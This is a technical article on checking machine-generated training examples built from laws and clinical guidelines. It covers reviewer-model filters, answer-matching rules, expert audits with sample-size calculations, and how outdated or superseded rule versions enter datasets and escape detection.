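The result for Level 4 is hard to interpret. Combining several provisions is the most difficult task, yet the reviewer kept all 441 pairs. At Level 1's rejection rate, it would have removed about 75. The pairs may have been unusually good, since this was the only level where the generator could decline to write anything. Alternatively, the reviewer may have been unable to judge them, or may not have reviewed them at all. The published review prompt supplies a single clause of the Civil Code and five pairs, which doesn't fit an example built from several sections. The team may have used another version for Level 4, but the paper doesn't include one.

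Planting errors would help to show how far the reviewer's perfect retention rate at Level 4 can be trusted. The developer takes pairs that a lawyer has approved at each level, deletes an exception from some, changes a deadline or a section number in others, and runs the reviewer on them. If the reviewer passes most of the damaged Level 4 pairs, its perfect retention rate means little. The test also shows which kinds of error the reviewer tends to miss at the other levels.

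GPT-4 both wrote and reviewed the pairs, so it may misread a provision the same way both times. Reviewing with a different model reduces that risk, but that model can still miss errors an expert would see. In the MeditronFO audit, for example, each of two reviewer models found only three of the six factual errors a clinician had marked.

### One match in eight attempts

For examples with an answer key, a developer can also check whether a model reaches the same answer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues kept a MeditronFO multiple-choice case if the model matched the key at least once in eight attempts, but even this lenient rule removed 11,646 of the 141,413 guideline cases (8.2%). Some cases may have been removed for reasons other than inaccuracy, because an attempt that ran out of space counted as a miss.

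Requiring only one match in eight attempts is a weak test. If the model chooses the keyed letter with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. A model guessing at random among four options would pass 90% of the cases. If the key is wrong and the model picks that wrong option only one time in ten, the case still has a 57% chance of staying in the dataset. When it stays, the developer keeps a response in which the model made that mistake.

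The filter can also remove correct cases. In 6.2% of all guideline cases, about three-quarters of the misses, every recorded attempt chose the same letter, which differed from the key. The generator may have written a bad key, or the guideline may recommend something the answering model didn't learn in training. If a guideline shortens a course of antibiotics from ten days to five, a model working from memory may answer "ten days" eight times, and the filter will discard a correct case. Developers most want to keep these cases, because training on guidelines is meant to teach models what they don't already know.

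Because gpt-oss-120b both wrote and answered the cases, its answer can match a wrong answer key when it repeats the same mistake, such as misreading a dosing table. Using a second model partly fixes this. The team also tried Qwen3.8-27B, which failed to reach the key on 6.2% of the guideline cases, so it must have matched some keys that gpt-oss-120b never reached.

Requiring six matches out of eight would cut a guesser's chance of passing to 0.4%, but it would discard even more of the unfamiliar guidance if the model still answered from memory. A better check would give a different model the guideline and require most of its attempts to match the answer key. Recommendations would no longer fail just for being unfamiliar, and a consistent mismatch would suggest a wrong key or an ambiguous question. A clinician could review a sample of these mismatches before the developer deletes the rest.

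### An order for the checks

A sensible order is to match citations, numbers and quotations first, then run an entailment model on each sentence of the answer, then run a reviewer model with a list of the provision's exceptions. Answer agreement comes last, for examples that have an answer key. A failed citation or quotation justifies rejecting the example, while a missing number or a low entailment score should send it on to the reviewer model. The table lists some typical errors in an answer about Article 33 and the first check that should catch each one.

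| Error in the answer | First check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| It cites Article 33(7) | Citation lookup |
| It sets the limit at 48 hours | Number matching, confirmed by the reviewer |
| It adds a duty to inform the police | Entailment model |
| It counts the 72 hours from the breach itself | Entailment model, or the reviewer if the wording is close to the source |
| It omits the exception for low-risk breaches | Reviewer with a list of exceptions |
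| It omits the duty under Article 34 to tell the people affected, and the generator received only Article 33 | None |
| It repeats a misreading that all the models share | None |
| It accurately states a version that is no longer in force | None |

Even better models won't catch the Article 34 omission or the outdated version if they can compare the answer only with the supplied text. To catch the omission, the developer has to retrieve the related provisions again, separately from the generator's search. To catch the outdated version, the developer has to compare the stored version with the current one. Usually, only someone who knows the field will notice a shared misreading when reading the example.

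## Expert audits, measured error rates and sample sizes

An expert who reads some of the examples can catch the shared misreadings that pass the automatic checks. If those examples are a random sample, the expert can also estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. Not every project takes this step; Abonizio and colleagues, for example, describe no expert reading of their 17,800 generated documents.

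### A clinician's reading of 60 items

One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the MeditronFO corpus and rejected 10 of them (16.7%). The items came from three generated sets: questions based on guidelines, exam-style questions modelled on existing ones, and open-ended cases modelled on cases clinicians had written. The clinician found ten ambiguous questions, six factual errors, four hallucinations and four unsafe recommendations. An item could have several faults, and a fault didn't always lead to rejection.

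With only 60 items and ten rejects, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from 9% to 28%. The interval is wider for the guideline questions, which accounted for two of the rejects. If each set supplied 20 items, the rejection rate for guideline questions was 10%, with an interval from 3% to 30%.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then regenerated truncated answers and dropped the items whose answers never matched the key. The 16.7% therefore describes the corpus before these changes, and they report no second reading by a clinician.

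### What reviewer models flagged in the final corpus

Two reviewer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, screened 200 random rows from each set in the final corpus. Each cell gives Gemini's figure first and Gemma's second.

| Set | Factual error | Hallucination | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public questions | 5.0% / 6.5% | 1.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% |
| New questions modelled on them | 9.5% / 6.5% | 4.5% / 5.0% | 1.5% / 4.5% |
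| Questions from guidelines | 14.0% / 13.1% | 8.0% / 14.1% | 3.0% / 9.5% |
| New open-ended cases | 26.0% / 8.0% | 9.0% / 4.5% | 14.0% / 6.5% |

Both models flagged the guideline questions for factual errors more than twice as often as the existing questions. That is surprising for the only set generated from source documents, but there are several possible reasons:

- Guideline answers contain more exact doses and thresholds, so they give a model more opportunities to be wrong.
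- People wrote the answer keys of the existing questions, while a model wrote those of the guideline questions.
- The answering model probably wrote its explanations without seeing the guideline, so much of the text in this set may not be grounded at all.
- If the reviewer models also worked from memory, they may have flagged correct recommendations that they didn't know.

A developer could test the last explanation by running the reviewer models again with the guideline in their context. Flags that disappear were probably false alarms.

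The result for the open-ended cases depends heavily on the choice of reviewer. Gemini flagged 26% of them for factual errors, and Gemma flagged 8%.

### Comparing the models with the clinician

Both models also assessed the clinician's 60 items. Each found three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations that the clinician had found, and raised many flags that the clinician had not. The paper measures agreement with the clinician on factual errors using Cohen's kappa, which was 0.23 for Gemini and 0.29 for Gemma. Kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. These values imply that Gemini flagged 12 items for factual errors and Gemma flagged 10. Some of the extra flags may be real errors that the clinician missed.

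A flag rate is therefore a poor estimate of an error rate. Counting Gemini's flags would have given a factual error rate of 20%, twice the clinician's figure, even though Gemini missed half of the errors the clinician found.

A broader screen worked better. It drops any item that the model scores −1 or lower on any of five criteria, such as safety or clinical soundness. This caught nine of the ten rejects with Gemini and eight with Gemma, though the models often missed the specific fault. It also dropped many items that the clinician had accepted.

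| | No screen | Gemma's screen | Gemini's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 60 | 41 | 34 |
| Rejects among them | 10 (16.7%) | 2 (4.9%) | 1 (2.9%) |
| Good items lost, out of 50 | 0 | 11 | 17 |

Gemini's stricter screen removes one more reject than Gemma's, but also removes six more good items. Losing a third of the good items may be acceptable if replacements are easy to generate. It is less acceptable if the lost items are mainly recommendations that the reviewer model hadn't learned. Someone should read the 17 lost items before a developer adopts the screen.

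These counts are too small to show which screen is better. The interval is 0.5% to 15% for one reject among 34 items, and 1% to 16% for two rejects among 41. One different decision by the clinician would change the comparison.

### Correcting a flag rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a way to correct a reviewer model's results using a calibration set, a group of items that people have labelled too. Let *s* be the share of bad items that the model flags and *a* the share of good items that it flags. If the model flags a share *f* of the dataset, the estimated share of bad items is:

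*r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Gemini's screen flagged 26 of the clinician's 60 items, so *f* is 0.433. On the same items, *s* is 0.9 and *a* is 17/50, or 0.34. With these values, the formula gives the clinician's 16.7%, as it should.

The same screen flagged 12.2% of the final corpus, and putting that into the formula gives −39%, which is impossible. Gemini flagged good items in the old sample almost three times as often as it flagged items of any kind in the new one, so the old calibration doesn't fit the new corpus. A developer who changes the pipeline needs an expert to label new items before the flag rate can be corrected. The interval around the result should reflect the uncertainty in both samples.

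### What other audits measured

For ObliQA, the dataset of questions on Abu Dhabi's financial rules, experts from the regulator read 991 questions and the 1,847 passages attached to them. They labelled every question as one they would expect to receive. They marked 86.9% of the passages as relevant, 9.1% as relevant but not directly answering the question, and 3.5% as irrelevant. The remaining eight passages had a null label.

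The overall figure combines very different results. Gokhan and colleagues generated some questions from a single passage and others from groups of two, three, four or ten. The experts found 99% of the passages relevant for one-passage questions and 96% for four-passage questions, but only 69% for two-passage questions. The paper doesn't explain this dip, and anyone using the dataset would do well to check the two-passage questions first.

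The review's 86.9% figure also measures the relevance of passages, not the correctness of answers. A passage on reporting data breaches is relevant to a question about deadlines even if a model later misstates the rule when answering from it.

Three other projects report how people reviewed generated questions and answers. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) used GPT-4 to write question-answer pairs from compliance documents at the drug company Roche. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used Qwen3-Max to write questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. *FoQA* (Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) used GPT-4-turbo to write questions and answers from Faroese Wikipedia articles. FoQA's source isn't a set of rules, but its review covered an unusually large number of pairs.

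| Project | Who read what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RegGuard | Two compliance officers, a random 15% of 967 pairs | Average scores out of 5: questions 2.89, answers 3.87, evidence 4.25 |
| Cardiology questions | One internist, all 160 questions | 40 corrected (25%) |
| FoQA | One native speaker, 4,130 pairs | 1,759 accepted (43%) |

The FoQA reviewer rejected any pair with a grammatical error, and GPT-4-turbo writes imperfect Faroese, so the difference in pass rates doesn't mean that ObliQA is twice as good as FoQA. Of FoQA's 4,130 pairs, 1,908 had a faulty question and only 222 were rejected for their answer. The RegGuard scores can't be converted into a pass rate, because an average of 3.87 could mean that most answers were fairly good or that some were excellent and others wrong.

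The audits also took place at different stages of filtering. The regulator's experts reviewed passages that a filter had already approved, while the MeditronFO clinician reviewed items produced before the team added its answer-matching filter. To compare two datasets, a developer would have to give the same reviewers a random sample from each, mixed together, with one set of instructions.

### How many examples to read

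The interval of 9% to 28% for the MeditronFO audit is a Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions in small samples. For an observed rate *p* among *n* items, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 100 rejects among 600 items, the rate would still be 16.7%, but the interval would narrow to 14–20%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items.

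Developers often need only an upper limit on the error rate, such as evidence that fewer than 1% of examples are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, the chance of reading *n* random examples without finding an error would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. So if an expert reads 299 random examples and finds no errors, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Each error found increases the number of examples the expert must read to support the same conclusion.

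| Rate to support | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer should choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before the expert starts reading. Someone who finds an error and then keeps adding examples until the numbers look acceptable is more likely to pass a bad dataset than the table shows. The table's figures also apply only if the expert notices every error. When two native speakers rechecked the 1,759 pairs that FoQA's reviewer had accepted, they found 41 (2.3%) that should have failed.

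Sample size matters just as much when checking batches. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), which presents a medical model, sends a batch of annotated data back for rework if fewer than 95% of the sampled items qualify. If 10% of a batch is bad, it passes 39% of the time when a reviewer reads 20 items and allows one failure, but about 6% of the time when the reviewer reads 100 items and allows five.

### Examples that share a source

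These calculations treat each example as independent evidence, but ten cases from one guideline can all contain the same misread dosing table. *VeRA* (2026) shows how to allow for this, using generated mathematics problems. Experts found no errors in 209 generated variants, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. The variants came from 149 families, each with a shared program for computing answers. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

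When a sample contains errors, a developer can estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples from each document and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If someone reads ten examples from each of 30 guidelines and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 examples provide about as much information as 81 independent ones.

It is better to read one example from each of 300 guidelines, picking guidelines in proportion to how many examples each supplied. If the expert finds an error, they can read the other examples from that guideline to see whether it recurs. Those extra examples help with repairs but shouldn't count towards the error rate.

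### Choosing which examples to read

A simple random sample will contain few examples of rare kinds. Level 4 questions, which combine several provisions, make up under 2% of the German pairs that Bashir and colleagues kept. A random 300 would include five or six of them, too few to show whether the reviewer model was right to keep them all. The developer can fix this by dividing the dataset into groups and sampling each one separately. Useful groups for regulations and guidelines are:

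- **Document or publisher.** Text extraction and out-of-date sources tend to affect whole documents.
- **Type of rule.** Deadlines, doses, exceptions and definitions go wrong in different ways.
- **Difficulty.** The four levels of the German dataset are ready-made groups.

In the cardiology study, a model answered the questions from memory, and the team confirmed 59 distinct errors in its answers. Of these, 25 involved a wrong number, 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, and eight gave the wrong recommendation class or level of evidence. Six applied a recommendation to the wrong patients, and six cited a part of the guideline that didn't contain the claim. Grounded examples should contain fewer errors, but it still makes sense to check numbers and the strength of recommendations with extra care.

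If some groups are over-represented in the sample, the developer has to weight the results by each group's share of the dataset. Masimov and colleagues did this when an internist judged 100 claims that their checking model had accepted. A second model had first checked a sample of 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The internist read all 11 and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict, and found errors in three of the 11 and two of the 89.

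Dividing five errors by 100 would give 5%, but the disputed claims make up 11% of that sample and only 3.7% of the 300. The weighted rate is:

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The disputed claims were wrong 12 times as often as the others (27% compared with 2.2%), so disagreement between two models is a good guide to where an expert should read more.

### Reading both accepted and rejected examples

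Many projects have an expert review only the examples that pass the machine checks. This measures the errors that remain in the dataset but not how many good examples the checks wrongly removed. Reviewing only the flagged examples would reveal those wrongful removals but miss the errors still in the dataset.

In the cardiology study, the checking model flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and the team audited every one. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guideline and were flagged by mistake, 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. A miss rate of 3.2% among the 14,274 accepted claims implies that the model let through about 450 errors, although the interval runs from 95 to 963. The accepted claims probably contained more errors than the flagged ones because there were so many more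 of them.

Automatic repair of flagged examples can also introduce errors. The pipeline rewrote flagged claims up to three times, and 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in its final answers came from these rewrites, which sometimes made a correct claim wrong. An expert should therefore review repaired examples as a separate group.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples and a reviewer model flags 2,000. An expert reads a random 100 of the flagged examples and 200 of the accepted ones, without knowing which are which, and finds 35 and 4 errors. The estimates are then:

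- Error rate before screening: 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 2% = 8.6%
- Error rate after removing the flagged examples: 2%, with an interval from 0.8% to 5%
- Good examples lost: 65% of 2,000, or about 1,300

The developer can use these three figures to decide whether to delete the flagged examples, pay an expert to sort them or improve the reviewer model. If the target is below 1%, the dataset isn't ready, and fixing the cause of the four accepted errors would be more useful than reading more examples.

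### What to record about the review

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing who decided what counted as an error. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) had three reviewers with medical expertise assess the answers to 30 questions against clinical guidelines. All three agreed on the accuracy of only 20 answers. An audit by a single reviewer, as in MeditronFO, could therefore produce quite different results if another clinician repeated it.

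In *SentryLine*, Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026) generated conversations from American guidelines on breast and prostate cancer. Two clinicians independently reviewed the 315 question-and-answer turns in the test set. They accepted each answer, revised it if it was mostly correct or rewrote it if it was substantially wrong. The review form recorded the reviewer's identifier on every row and included a notes field, where reviewers could report an ambiguous question or a possibly outdated guideline without resolving the problem alone. The two clinicians reconciled their decisions afterwards.

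The form should also record the type of error, because different types need different repairs. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), three reviewers assessed computer rules generated from British cancer guidelines and used separate categories for missed information (a failure of completeness) and hallucinated content (a failure of support). A generator that leaves out exceptions may need more source text, while one that invents duties may need stricter instructions.

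It also helps to check separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is in the source. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists did this for 80 reference answers, judging whether each was clinically correct and whether they could find it in the guideline. An answer that is medically correct but absent from the guideline is unsupported, while a medically doubtful answer that matches the guideline suggests a problem with the guideline.

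The reviewer needs the same version of the source that the generator used, and the audit should record the version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August gave the police this power. A reviewer who checked today's code would reject the correct answer that the order was unlawful.

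The record should include the reviewers' original verdicts and how they settled disagreements. For *CrossLex* (2026), a test set covering several legal systems, two legally trained people read each item independently, and the team resolved disagreements by consulting the official legal sources. Revised items were validated again. If the official text doesn't settle a dispute, the developer should leave the example out or rewrite it to state the uncertainty, because deciding by majority vote would make an open legal question look settled.

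## How outdated rules enter the data and how to catch them

Even a faithful example may state an outdated rule. Such rules get into a dataset in several ways:

- The collection contains an old document without dates, such as a guideline that a hospital saved years ago and the publisher has since revised.
- A search finds both the old text and the new one, and ranks the old one higher.
- The generator or the answering model recalls a superseded rule from its own training and writes that instead.
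- The example was correct when the generator wrote it, but the rule has changed since.

Any dataset about current law will become outdated as the law changes. For 156,650 court decisions, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the text of each cited section of Thai law on the day of the decision with its text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions went back to 1935.

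A new dataset goes out of date more slowly than a century of case law, so the team's earlier test set, written from 2024 statutes, is a closer comparison. After two years, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text. At that rate, about 550 of the 23,905 German question-answer pairs would need attention after two years.

Test sets are unlikely to reveal that a model has learned an outdated rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least some answers, but only ten date every item and none grades a model on which version of a statute it used. If the answer key is also outdated, a model that learned the old rule may score higher than one that learned the current rule.

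### The dates a record needs

To work out whether a provision's stored wording governs a particular example, a program needs four dates. For Article 33 of the GDPR they are:

| Date | What it marks | Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The official journal prints the text | 4 May 2016 |
| Entry into force | The text becomes part of the law | 24 May 2016 |
| End of validity | An amendment or repeal ends this version | None so far |
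| Facts governed | The events to which the rule applies | From 25 May 2018 |

A firm that discovered a breach in June 2017 had no duty to report it under Article 33 of the GDPR, although the regulation had been in force for more than a year. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) gives two other cases where the date a law enters into force differs from the date from which it applies. A tax statute may enter into force in October but apply only to taxable events from the following January. A more lenient criminal law can apply to offences committed before it existed.

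The newest text is therefore often the wrong one for a question about past events. In one of the Thai cases, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected her claim in 2014 because the section then in force didn't include siblings among the eligible heirs. An amendment added them the following year. A model that uses today's section would produce the wrong answer, that the sister was entitled to the money.

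Clinical guidelines are simpler in this respect, because doctors normally follow the current version. An older version matters mainly when someone asks whether past care met the standard of its time. But publishers don't always give a guideline an end date, so the record should include any dates they do give for publication, last review and withdrawal.

Storing the date someone last checked the record against an official source also helps, because an empty end date can mean either that the provision is still in force or that nobody has checked whether it ended.

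### The proposed change to Article 33

Article 33 may soon need a second record. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a firm would have to notify the regulator only when a breach is "likely to result in a high risk", and the time limit would increase from 72 to 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025). The proposal would also introduce a common notification template and a list of situations in which a high risk is likely, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*.

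None of this is law yet, and the final figures could differ from the Commission's. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but White reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council's version would also extend deadlines and revise which breaches firms have to report, and that no obligation had changed as of early November. Campaigners were still appealing to legislators on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

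If legislators did adopt the Commission's version, all four of the Article 33 examples from earlier would change:

| Example | Answer under the present text | Answer under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When can a controller leave a breach unreported to the authority? | When it is unlikely to result in a risk | When it is not likely to result in a high risk |
| An online shop finds that someone got into its customer database. Must it report, and how quickly? | Yes, unless a risk is unlikely; within 72 hours where feasible | Only if a high risk is likely; within 96 hours |
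| A dental practice discovers at 9 a.m. on Tuesday that an intruder has copied patient files. | Report by 9 a.m. on Friday where feasible | Report by 9 a.m. on Saturday, if a high risk is likely |
| A theatre's email list leaks, with some risk to subscribers but not a high one. | Tell the authority | No need to tell the authority |

The theatre's answer reverses, while the dental scenario needs a new fact about whether a high risk is likely, because it mentions only a risk to patients. A generator that swaps "risk" for "high risk" in the old answer will get the threshold wrong. It will write "unless the breach is unlikely to result in a high risk", so a firm that can't tell how serious a breach is would have to report it. The firm might not have to under the proposal, which requires a report only when a high risk is likely.

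The answers in the middle column are correct for now. If the amendment passes, an example that gives the date of an earlier breach will stay correct, but the answer to an undated question such as "How long do we have?" will be wrong from the day the amendment applies. If a firm discovers a breach just before that day, the answer may depend on the amendment's transitional rules, so the generator would need those in its source text. The UK GDPR wouldn't change, because EU amendments don't apply to it.

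A proposal can also enter the data as law before it is adopted. Many recent web pages about Article 33 mention 96 hours, and a pipeline that ranks the newest text first could present that figure as current law. Similar names add to the risk. MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker* lists a separate Digital Omnibus on AI, on which Parliament and the Council reached agreement in May 2026. A program searching for news of "the Digital Omnibus" could find that agreement and wrongly mark the GDPR amendment as adopted.

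### What models remember

A generator can rely on what it learned in training even when it has the source text. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested how much outdated medical knowledge models remember. Its 16,501 questions were built from the abstracts of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from many medical studies and updates its conclusions as new studies appear. The answer to each question is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For 512 questions, a later review reached a different conclusion from an earlier one. For example, the evidence on long-term antibiotics against repeated urinary infections in children was insufficient in 2011, but by 2019 it supported a possible small benefit.

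Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, giving the outdated answer between 32% (OLMo 2) and 41% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give the outdated one a third of the time. Always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the old verdict on 237 of the questions. Six of the eight models matched the old answers better than the new ones, though mostly by a small margin.

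The team found more informative evidence in OLMo 2's public training corpus, where the titles of older reviews occur more often than those of recent ones because they have had longer to spread across the web. On the full set of questions, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before.

Models tested on Chinese law showed a bias in the other direction. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after China's Civil Code had replaced several older statutes in 2021. Half of the judgments applied the new code, and the rest applied the old statutes because the decisive events had happened before the change. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to pick the right provisions in the right version. The score was the number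 of provision-version pairs that both the model and the court chose, divided by the number that either chose.

With their reasoning modes on, all nine models scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code to a case governed by the old law. The models made these errors even though they could tell whether a provision came from the code or its predecessor at least 88% of the time, and did well on abstract questions about which law governs which events. A hint in the prompt about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.01 to 0.11. Developers should therefore choose the right version of the law for the generator rather than rely on a reminder in the prompt.

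In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite Chinese statutory articles as they stood in different years. Every model did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of its training data, and worse on earlier and later ones. A generator working from memory is therefore likely to show both biases, missing an amendment from last month and applying recent law to an old case.

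Models also struggle to recall dates. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked about the history of Chinese statutes in three ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the model's reasoning mode.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| When did this version take effect? | 87.8 / 85.8 | 78.6 / 80.6 |
| Which version was in force on this date? | 59.5 / 60.6 | 60.0 / 58.6 |
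| Was this version in force on this date? | 64.2 / 92.9 | 66.9 / 90.8 |

Reasoning helps greatly with the last question, which names the version and has only two possible answers. It barely helps with the middle question, which requires knowledge of which versions exist. A table of dates is enough to answer all three questions without a language model.

### When the prompt contains the wrong version

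A model that is given a source text relies much less on memory, but its answers then depend heavily on which text it is given. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested this on 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions. They gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had cited, once in the version in force at the time and once in today's version, and graded the answers out of 10 using the Thai bar examination's rubric.

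Using today's version lowered the score by 0.25 points where the section had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed, since the models then had no provision to read. Among the amended sections, scores fell by 0.45 on the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, but didn't fall on the 331 where it had changed only the wording. Checking section numbers doesn't reveal the difference, because both versions have the same number.

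An old document can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), reports this result and also found that larger models do better when the prompt states when the old evidence stops applying. Grounded generation probably increases the risk, because the generator is instructed to trust the document over its own knowledge.

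*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) argues that similarity search does little to keep outdated rules out of the data. Two versions of a section may differ by one number, which makes their vectors almost identical, and the search ranks the older one higher if its wording happens to be closer to the query. Fan and colleagues found that AI agents rarely add a date to their searches.

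To fix this, they attach a start and end date to every article and remove versions outside the relevant period before ranking the rest. Filtering after ranking can leave out the right provisions, because if the program keeps only ten results, old versions of the same few articles may fill the list. Fan and colleagues use a language model to extract the date from each user's question. A developer generating training examples can set the date directly and avoid extraction errors.

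All this requires the full text of each version. Legislatures often publish only the changes, such as an instruction to replace "72" with "96" in a certain paragraph, and somebody has to apply them. Language models do this poorly. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Prior and colleagues (2025) in which models produced exactly the right consolidated text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. The lower figure is about what one would expect, since two steps that each succeed half the time would both succeed a quarter of the time. Any difference from the correct text counts as a failure, so some failures may be punctuation slips that leave the rule intact, but a lost "not" would count the same. An official consolidated text is much safer where one exists. Otherwise, a lawyer should compare the model's version with the amending act.

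De Martim points out that a new law may conflict with an old one without mentioning it, and lawyers then treat the old rule as repealed. No table of amendments can settle such cases. He recommends that a system flag them for human interpretation instead of silently inferring the repeal.

### Do reviewer models notice a replaced document?

Records of amendments have gaps because official consolidations lag behind and extraction programs miss some changes. In November 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether a reviewer model could detect the missing changes. They used technical standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, called RFCs, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which replaced which.

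The team drew 48 replacements from the list. Each question asked which document specified a certain subject on a certain date, and each replacement led to four answers for the reviewer to judge:

| Item | What the answer cites | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, on a date after its replacement | No |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old document, on a date before the new one existed | Yes |
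| Decoy | A different old document, which a newer one updates but doesn't replace | Yes |

The date control exposes a reviewer that objects to any old citation, and the decoy exposes one that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. The reviewer saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence announcing the replacement. It was credited with catching a fault only if it said that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

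When the prompt included a correct line from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple lookup in the same record also catches all 48. The team then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each model caught.

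| What the reviewer saw besides both texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The "in force" line as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| The "in force" line with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

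Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with none. In most of the misses, including all 23 of Gemini's, the model raised no objection. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was true but barely helped. When the team removed a different random half of the replacements, 12 of which had also been removed the first time, all four models again lost catches and gained none.

With the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught nearly all of the faults they had stopped catching, although Claude had stopped catching only eight and its recovery wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered little. In a later, exploratory run, the team let reviewers report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had evidently detected many of the conflicts it hadn't reported before. The other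 three rarely or never used the option.

The warning restored the catches but also brought back false objections. With the "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly objected to none of the 48 decoys. With the warning, they objected to eight and six respectively, the same as with no record at all. The models seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

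In a real collection, updates may far outnumber full replacements. Suppose 1,000 examples cite a document that has a newer companion, and in 50 of them the newer document has replaced the cited one but the record doesn't show this. At GPT-5.5's rates with the warning, the reviewer would flag about 48 of those 50, but also about 158 of the other 950. Fewer than one in four flags would be correct, so a flag is a reason to check the official source before deleting anything.

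Date controls were also useful because they revealed false alarms. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five.

### How far internet standards resemble law

RFCs are an easy case because a new RFC usually repeats much of the old one's abstract, and in 33 of the 48 pairs the titles were nearly the same. On those 33 pairs, with no record, the models caught between 29 and 33 faults. On the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 still caught 13, but Claude caught seven and Gemma two. A law that replaces three older acts under a new name would probably be harder to recognise than most of these standards.

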